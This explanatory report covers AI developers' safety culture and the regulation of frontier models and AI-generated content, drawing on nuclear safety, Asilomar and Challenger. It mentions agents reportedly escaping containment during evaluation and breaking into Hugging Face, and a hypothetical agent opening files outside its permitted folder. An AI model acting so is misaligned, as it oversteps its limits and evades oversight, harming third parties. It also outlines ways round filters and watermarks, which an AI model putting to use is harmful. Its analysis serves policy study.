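# Caution among AI developers and the regulation of AI-generated content and frontier AI

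## What AI-generated content and frontier AI are, and who can act on them

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. AI developers and legislators could each bring both under tighter control. Developers could adopt a culture of caution, in which they search for dangers, report them and hold back when they are unsure, though how far such a culture can govern what AI systems produce is an open question. Legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed or passed binding rules for the most capable systems.

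The two subjects overlap, since a frontier model can also write a fake news report, but they cause harm in different ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), criminals already use AI systems to make material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, although systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Such material does harm when it reaches people, and a small, cheap model may be enough to make it. A frontier model can do harm even if nobody publishes its output, for instance by helping a novice develop a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out.

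Rules for frontier models and rules for AI-generated content can therefore miss different harms. Legislators often identify frontier models by a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An app that makes fake nude images from photographs of people can run on a model far below any such threshold, so a frontier law would not cover it. A duty to label AI-generated content would cover the app, but it would do little about a model that explains a cyberattack to someone who asked for the explanation and knows that an AI system wrote it.

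### The main terms

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Some do one thing, such as composing music, while others run on general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of tasks.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) provides the most cited definition of frontier AI. It covers highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes would be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include designing chemical weapons, evading human control and mass-producing persuasive, personalised disinformation, so the debate about frontier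 AI also concerns AI-generated content. The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, for which the paper recommends more targeted regulation. The paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute.

Legislators have needed a measurable way to define frontier AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities" for those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer may still argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold.

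A developer is the organisation that trains a model or puts it on the market. EU law uses the word "provider", which also covers a company that commissions a system and sells it or gives it away under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity, such as a newspaper that illustrates articles with generated pictures. Under the AI Act, someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A platform is a service, such as a social network or a video site, on which users post and share material that the platform may have had no part in making.

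The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. The AI Act exempts some openly released models from part of the paperwork, provided that the licence is free and the developer also publishes information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

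### Norms, promises, codes and laws

Several sorts of rule already bear on these people, and they differ mostly in what happens to somebody who ignores them.

A professional norm is an expectation that practitioners hold of one another, for example that a team tests a model for dangerous behaviour before release. Anyone who flouts it risks their reputation or their colleagues' trust. (The established term for an organisation's shared attitudes and practices on safety, which comes from nuclear power and aviation, is safety culture.)

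A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are plans for managing severe risks as models improve. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law.

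A code of practice that supports a law is harder to classify. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, finalised on 10 June 2026, sets out in detail how companies can meet the AI Act's duties on marking and disclosure. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, while companies that do not sign must prove compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. The code also settles details that the Act leaves open. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from watermarking, whereas the Act has no exception for short texts.

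A binding rule applies whether or not a company has agreed to it, and an authority can punish a breach. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the transparency duties, and €35 million or 7% for breaching the prohibitions. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one.

Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be sufficient for frontier models. Their judgement carries some weight because the group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and so it came partly from inside the industry, although they warned that not every author endorsed every claim.

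### The law in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, requires openness about AI-generated content and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Most of these duties fall on providers and deployers, including foreign ones when people in the Union use their systems' output. National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* recorded in the summer of 2026 that several countries had yet to appoint theirs. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),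 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added these last two responsibilities when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed the regulation to lighten the burden on business. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more and added a new prohibition. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
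| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including disclosure of deepfakes, marking of output from new generative systems, and Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
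| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The United States has state laws on frontier models but no federal law. According to a survey by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois and Connecticut have passed requirements that are narrower or start later. The bills in Congress for audits, incident reports and shutdown powers had not become law when he wrote, and still had not at the start of December. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group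 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would still apply, and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

### A fake video from training to sharing

A hypothetical case shows how many people stand between a model and the public. Four days before an election, a video appears that looks like hidden-camera footage of a finance minister taking an envelope of cash in a restaurant, but the meeting never happened.

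Months earlier, a developer trains a video model on a large collection of film. The developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. The European Union's amending regulation includes both measures in a list of possible safeguards concerning sexual material, but they would also be useful here. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so legal pressure is light at this stage and much depends on the developer's own caution. But even a very careful developer cannot clean the data so that the model can show an actor accepting an envelope but not a minister doing the same.

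At the next stage, release, our developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers it through a website. The developer can decline to offer realistic video of real people, which would stop this model from making this video, but not a rival's model. It can also build in a watermark, a signal that a detector can find but a viewer does not notice, or attach signed metadata about the file's origin. The EU now requires some machine-readable mark. A mark helps only if someone further along checks for it.

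Next, a user requests the video. A user who wants to deceive won't be cautious, so all the caution has to come from the developer. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can screen the prompt, scan the finished video and suspend an account that keeps trying. A filter will probably catch a request that names the minister, but it may miss one in which the user uploads her photograph, calls her a friend and asks for a birthday scene with an envelope. Caution is most likely to work at this stage, but it still depends on the developer anticipating how users will try to get around the safeguards.

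Different duties apply when the video is published. It fits the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, which is generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the user works for a campaign consultancy, the consultancy is a deployer and must disclose that the video is artificial. A cautious consultancy would not post the video, while a dishonest one would post it without a label and hope that nobody traces it. If the user is a private individual with a grudge, the disclosure duty may not apply, since the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Lawyers could dispute whether a public post about an election is purely personal. On the ban on intimate imagery, William Fry similarly notes that the conduct of private individuals remains largely a matter for national criminal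 law.

Most viewers come across the video when it is shared. The platform can look for the developer's mark, add a label, limit the video's spread or take it down. The AI Act leaves platforms' liability as hosts to a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act. A careful platform can do a lot at this point, perhaps more than anyone else after the prompt was written, but people have already seen the copies it acts on, and it cannot control what they send one another through other services. People could also hesitate before forwarding the video, but many will believe it and so have no particular reason to be cautious.

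### The same video made at home

Suppose instead that the user downloads an open-weight video model and runs it on a computer at home. The developer may have trained this model just as carefully, but no longer sees the prompt, has no account to suspend and cannot scan the result. With some skill, the user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If separate software adds the watermark, the user can delete that software.

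One of the basic difficulties of regulating frontier models, according to Anderljung and colleagues, is that people can get round a model's safeguards once it spreads. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover its prohibitions or transparency duties, so a developer that releases a complete video generator must still ensure that the output carries a mark. The law can reasonably ask less of the developer after release. In its passage on sexual material, the European Union's amending regulation distinguishes providers that keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, from others, and makes corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, including whether it was released as open source.

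Developers exercise almost all their control over an open-weight model when they decide whether to publish the weights, because they cannot recall the copies afterwards. Other developers' caution does not make up for a mistaken release, since a user needs only one suitable model and will pick the most permissive.

When the video reaches the platform, it looks the same but no longer carries a mark. Moderators have to rely on detection software, complaints from the minister's office or journalists who check whether the restaurant exists. The election is four days away, and the minister may have a remedy against the maker under national law if anyone can identify them.

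## What a culture of caution is

Developers have most of their influence over a model before they release it, so how people inside the company behave in the months leading up to release matters a great deal. Few researchers have studied the culture of caution among AI developers, but many have studied safety culture in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries.

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People in the industry then used it for some years without agreeing on what it meant. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at a nuclear plant overriding priority and as much attention as their significance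 warrants. The definition covers both organisations and individuals because staff can ignore good rules, and a company can give careful staff no time to be careful. A plant that treated every trivial fault as an emergency would not meet the definition, because its attention would be out of proportion to the faults.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, puts more weight on conflicts between goals. Its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff together commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals. Experts have never settled on one wording. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists four others, the plainest of which is "The way we do things around here".

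### The observable parts

The IAEA's group looked for behaviour that would reveal attitudes to safety, since attitudes can't be observed directly. Leaders reveal theirs when safety costs money. The group wanted operators to state publicly that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, and it warned against rewarding staff for output alone. When a plant stays shut longer than planned for safety reasons, what managers tell their staff about the delay is good evidence of their priorities. The equivalent in an AI company would be delaying a launch because the testers asked for two more weeks, and not tying bonuses to meeting the launch date.

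Staff with a questioning attitude ask before each task what could go wrong, whether anything is unusual and whether they know enough to proceed. The IAEA's group says this becomes largely automatic on routine work, while new tasks call for slower thought and written procedures. Much of the work on a new frontier model needs this slower approach. The NRC gave an example of the opposite attitude in the Federal Register (2011), describing security officers who slept in a "ready room" during their shift at a nuclear plant. It linked such incidents to complacency, weak supervision and barriers to raising concerns.

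People also have to be able to report problems without fear. The IAEA group thinks managers should still discipline gross negligence, but in a way that does not teach staff to hide their errors. The NRC issued a policy on reporting without fear in 1996, after retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone nuclear plant. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), a briefing by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says plant workers have since told inspectors that they are reluctant to take problems to their managers, and that the NRC responds by warning the owner of a possible "chilled work environment". Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, passes on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's advice that a company should keep its inquiry into a mishap separate from performance reviews, explain how it reaches its judgements and allow appeals.

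A near miss is an error or failure that happened to do no damage. The IAEA's group took it as an excellent sign when staff reported even errors without apparent consequences, because a plant can learn from these with little or no harm done. AI developers have near misses too, for example when a tester finds a week before launch that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer learns much more by asking why earlier tests missed the problem than by fixing only that one prompt.

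The last part is authority to stop work. The IAEA's group told staff to stop and think when a problem arises, and to seek help if they need it. Some industries let any worker halt a job without first persuading the person responsible for the schedule. In an AI company, someone responsible for safety would need the power to block a release, and it would matter a good deal whether the chief executive could immediately overrule them.

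### Frameworks, codes, publicity and licences

A written safety framework can require a test, but the culture affects whether a tester who gets an odd result on the evening before the deadline repeats the test or calls the result noise. The IAEA's group likewise said that sound procedures at nuclear plants are not enough if people follow them mechanically. An ethics code is even more general than a safety framework. It commits its signatories to values such as avoiding harm, but usually doesn't specify who should do what on a particular day.

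Publicity is hard to tell from culture, since a company with a poor culture can describe a good one. The IAEA's group expected everyone in the industry to answer its report with "But this is what we do already", so it added detailed questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, an online guide, recommends a method from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. An investigator looks for places where an organisation's behaviour conflicts with its stated policies, and then asks what drives the behaviour.

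A licensed profession adds compulsion. Doctors cannot lawfully practise without a licence, and a professional body or public authority decides who gets one, hears complaints and can take it away. This removes some dangerous doctors. It also helps careful ones refuse an employer's improper orders, because they can point out that anyone who obeyed, including a replacement, would lose their licence.

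AI development has several features of a profession. Its practitioners usually have long specialised training and review one another's papers, and some have publicly resigned over safety. It also has voluntary ethics codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, can expel a member who violates its code, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. AI developers need no formal qualification or registration, so an engineer whom one company dismisses for recklessness can join a competitor the following week. Individual licences would fit the work poorly, because hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model and the executives who decide on its release may not be engineers.

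### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a licensing body, and the most encouraging case is from molecular biology. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment.

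In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

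The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, then issued guidelines in 1976 for the laboratories it paid for, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause, but weaker evidence that their pause prevented a disaster.

Conditions in 1974 made the pause easier. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another. They depended on public grants, which the funder could withhold, and they had little money at stake because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. The letter also named particular experiments, so researchers knew what they had to give up. Most of the wait was over within about seven months.

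AI developers share some of this culture. Researchers in the field raised the alarm themselves, before any catastrophe, and governments have started to follow with rules. But the field is larger and more divided. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published the safety frameworks they promised around an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others had promised frameworks but not published them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier models, so no public funder can attach conditions to that money, and a company that waits loses revenue to competitors that don't. It is also harder to identify an experiment that everyone should postpone, because the same training run may produce both a dangerous ability and a better coding assistant.

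### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

Asilomar concerned a danger that nobody had yet encountered. People who work with a danger every day may gradually stop noticing it, even when they are conscientious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case, following her analysis.

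Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In the years before the accident, engineers found that some rings had eroded in flight, which the design did not allow for, and they openly documented the damage. But the shuttle had come back safely each time, and people at NASA and its contractors began to take this as evidence that the joint could tolerate some erosion. Further damage no longer surprised them, and each safe landing made it easier to approve the next flight.

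Meanwhile the launch schedule kept slipping. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but under the pressure to fly, anyone who objected eventually had to show that it was unsafe. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference that the O-rings might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. The decision-makers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

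The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called the erosion one of the "warnings that something is wrong" in a passage quoted in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). He explained that the reasoning was wrong because, when a part behaves in a way that its designers did not expect and do not fully understand, they cannot tell from an earlier safe flight how far the behaviour will go next time.

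Vaughan argued that competent people sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organisation had for years given them reasons to believe it. She rejected the explanation that managers weighed seven lives against a schedule and chose the schedule. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors did know of the risk, but that the organisation failed to put their knowledge together. NASA also had several parts of a safety culture. Its engineers and contractors inspected the rings, recorded what they found and raised an objection the night before the launch. They lacked leaders who would accept another delay on incomplete evidence.

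### The application to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in a similar way. They describe four mechanisms and find each of them in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** A few companies race one another, and the United States races China, so people come to see a test that might delay a release as an obstacle.
- **False assurance from past success.** When a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe after release, developers take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound.
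- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart, and ordinary division of labour can keep a warning from the people who decide.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write, run and enforce most of their own tests, much as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

A hypothetical example shows how the mechanisms could combine. A developer tests an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and tells it to work only in one folder. In one run out of a thousand, the agent opens files elsewhere. The testers report this, the team adds a monitor and the release goes well. The next model opens files outside its folder in one run out of two hundred, but by then the team has a name for the behaviour, monitors it and has already released a model that showed it. Nobody has broken a rule,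 but a colleague who wants to delay the third model has to explain why it should be treated differently from the earlier ones.

The paper argues from cases that all ended badly: *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX crashes. Studying disasters can show how an organisation drifts, but not how many organisations work under the same pressures and stay safe, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from healthcare to oil and gas. This suggests that the pattern is common, but does not show how often it leads to disaster.

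Their evidence about AI companies is thinner. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their frameworks, but the paper acknowledges that both would also happen in organisations that were learning from experience. The paper also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that the agents were dangerous, but to establish normalization, one would also have to know what warnings people at OpenAI had seen beforehand and how they had come to regard them.

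AI also differs from the earlier cases. Drift could be harder to spot, because an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it may be unclear whether a model's odd answer is a warning. However, AI companies employ people to think about exactly these dangers and discuss them in public far more than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the incentives stay the same, though they concede that they cannot easily verify this. They propose that future work check whether companies' frameworks change when new safety information appears, which would be a sign of learning, or loosen when a competitor gets ahead, which would be a sign that the companies are normalizing risk.

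### Whether anyone can install a culture

A government that wanted AI developers to have a better safety culture could not simply order one, because what works at one company may not work at another. Dobbe, drawing on Dekker, reports that there is no simple formula for building a safety culture, and that stricter procedures and checklists have sometimes made matters worse. Kroll and colleagues describe companies that perform risk management as an end in itself, so that the paperwork no longer has much to do with the risk.

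Schein (2014) gives a small example in a draft for an IAEA meeting. Rules and persuasion had failed to make doctors wash their hands often enough. When someone brought groups of doctors together and sincerely asked them why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, so hospitals installed washing stations that were easier to reach. This worked better than exhorting the doctors, but the hospitals knew what to change only because the doctors had felt free to admit that they were not washing their hands.

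The NRC similarly states an expectation in its policy statement, and it noted in a brochure, NRC (2012), that its list of traits was "not developed for inspection purposes". But it also licenses and inspects the plants, and after workers found serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, it changed its inspections to detect signs of a weak culture. The IAEA's group likewise began its account with legislation, which in its view sets the national basis for safety culture. Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for a culture of caution under a strong regulator, and provides little evidence of what a culture can achieve alone.

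For AI policy, this suggests laws about the conditions in which people work. A legislature could forbid companies to punish employees who report a danger, even though it cannot make engineers curious. Barkett and colleagues recommend several such measures. Safety staff would have a reporting line separate from the launch schedule and could stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Managers would answer safety objections in writing. Employees could report incidents anonymously and without blame, as American aviation staff already can. A company would widen a staged release only when it had positive evidence of safety. A determined company could still comply with minimal effort, but it would find it harder to keep bad news from the people who need it.

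### How to assess a culture

Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by sending teams of international experts to watch staff at work, read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, and examine past decisions. The IAEA's group suggested asking, for instance, whether staff follow procedures even when they know a quicker way, and whether colleagues respect someone with a good attitude to safety. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers should have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score well enough in an independent assessment of it.

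Surveys are cheaper than site visits, but they depend on people believing that answering honestly is safe and worthwhile. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture*, participants in a focus group on a 2009 safety culture survey expected the survey to have little or no effect.

Investigators can also assess a culture thoroughly after an accident, although that is too late for the victims. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their tendency to relax when the car drove itself. It traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture.

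Before an accident, outsiders can assess frontier developers mostly through documents. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture, meaning that their frameworks mentioned it barely or not at all. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on this criterion, with 75%, because it described safety drills, interviews with engineering teams and risk-aware practices in daily work. Anthropic received 50% for compulsory security training. xAI, which had written that it might survey its employees, also received 50%.

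SaferAI scored the freedom to speak up separately. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both received 90%. Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI received 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, and Anthropic has replaced the version of its own framework that SaferAI scored.

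A low score on risk culture means that a company wrote little about the subject in one document. Its staff may still be careful, and a company with a high score may not do what it wrote, as xAI did not when it released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. The scores also measure whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. An anonymous reporting channel gets the same credit whether employees trust it or think their manager can guess who wrote each message. Interviewing those employees and checking what happened to the last few people who used the channel would be more informative. Stelling and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot distinguish such cases without independent audits.

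## Whether developers' restraint can govern AI-generated content

Outsiders learn only a little about a company's culture from its documents, but they can examine what its systems produce. Researchers can count AI-generated images, check whether they are marked as such, and send requests that a careful service should refuse. This makes AI-generated content a good test of whether developers' caution works when no law requires it.

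The case for relying on restraint is simple. If developers refuse dangerous requests, mark what their systems produce and delay releases that worry them, little harmful or deceptive material will reach the public. Legislators will then not need detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. The argument has four premises:

- A few developers control most generation.
- Their safeguards work.
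- They adopt the safeguards even when these cost them users or revenue.
- Less careful suppliers do not fill the gap.

Developers' restraint does not have to stop every fake, since no law would either. But the premises of the case for restraint must all be true at once, because even a watermark that works well, for instance, achieves nothing if the developer never switches it on.

### A few models behind many services

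Few companies train the leading image models. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators chosen from Google's search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. Of the services that disclosed which other company's model they ran on, almost all used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If a handful of such developers were careful, their precautions could in principle reach hundreds of apps.

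Both developers build invisible watermarks into some of their models, but the researchers could not find the watermarks in many services that used those models. Stability AI's own website marked its images, while a Stability AI model on Hugging Face produced unmarked ones. Anyone who builds an app on a downloaded or rented model has a separate choice to make about marks and labels, and may never have thought about it.

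Developers can also lose control of a model sooner than they intended. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Rijsbosch and colleagues counted services rather than images. A popular service may produce more pictures in a day than an obscure app does in a year, so the choices of three or four big companies could matter far more than the number of apps suggests. This is a good argument for relying on developers' restraint in everyday use, but a weaker one for deliberate abuse, because abusers look for the most permissive tool, however few people use it.

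### How well the safeguards work

Some of the companies that ran their own models refused when Rijsbosch and colleagues asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Refusal is the only one of the usual safeguards that protects much against sexual deepfakes, because they hurt the person shown even if every viewer knows they are fake.

Detection is harder, especially for text. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, whereas the methods of the time reached the low to mid 90s. Even a low error rate produces many mistakes at scale. If a university checks 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce 1,000 false accusations.

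A watermark makes AI-generated text easier to detect, but editing the text weakens the watermark. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* gives OpenAI's figures for the watermark the company announced in October 2026. Replacing one word in ten with a synonym lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and changing a quarter of the words lowered it to 17%.

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if experts can get around them. Some abuse is probably impulsive, and a teenager who would make a fake nude of a classmate with one tap may not bother to install a model and learn how to run it. Safeguards are less likely to deter organised fraudsters and propagandists, who would use the workarounds often enough to justify learning them.

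### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the passage, including an insider's remark that releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button".

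OpenAI explained its position on text watermarking in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described its watermark as highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing, but users could remove it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language, and noted that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a huge volume of text. It had put images and audio first because it considered them riskier.

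A false accusation of cheating is also a harm, so a cautious developer could sincerely decide to wait. Some evidence supports the worry about second-language writers. Xie analysed 1,500 essays from an English-language test and concluded in *Silent Discrimination* that watermarking could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools. However, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the well-known evidence of bias concerns detectors that judge style. A watermark detector looks for a secret key, so that evidence does not apply to it directly.

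OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate, which it left out of its public list. In a survey it commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a passage of the *Journal* article quoted in Willison (2024). But Digital Trends reports that 69% of ChatGPT users expected false accusations and about 30% would stop using the chatbot, though other reports say that the 30% would only use it less. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this commercial concern mattered compared with the technical objections.

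The fear of losing users had some basis. After Anthropic began watermarking the text of its new models in August 2026, some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, according to business press reports described by Nemecek and colleagues. But Google has watermarked text in the consumer versions of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, well before any European duty applied, so a large company can evidently adopt this safeguard voluntarily.

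OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT text once EU law required it. In October 2026 it published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which presents the watermark as a response to the AI Act. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, the watermark covers ChatGPT text only in the European Union, while software developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models. Translating an essay removes its watermark in any country, so the technical objections cannot explain why ChatGPT text is watermarked only in the EU.

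### The White House promises

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary public commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

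Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

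Companies scored highest on the watermarking and provenance commitment, averaging 92%, but this average overstates what the industry did, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met the commitment without doing anything. The other eight, including Apple, which scored zero, averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17%, according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if, as the paper also reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. Weight security matters for AI-generated content because a thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. But some companies may protect their weights well without disclosing how, which Wang and colleagues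 accept as legitimate.

Wang and colleagues came close to measuring a culture of caution with an indicator of whether a company had a named trust and safety team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, published enough to earn the point. Like SaferAI's scores, this indicator measures only what companies disclosed.

The wording of the promises also gave companies considerable leeway. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted OpenAI's 2023 promise of "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarks, with the text watermark it was withholding. But the indicators, which Wang and colleagues copied word for word from the commitments, cover only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could leave its text unmarked and still receive a full score for provenance. The White House had also set up no way to monitor the companies.

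### The wider market for images

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 services rather than relying on companies' promises. They generated at least two pictures with each service, one from a harmless prompt and one from a prompt for a deepfake, and then searched the files and the companies' documentation for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 services (38%). Only four services (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. The use of machine-readable marks varied by type of service.

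| Type of service | Services tested | With a machine-readable mark | With an automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Service that rents access to other companies' models | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |

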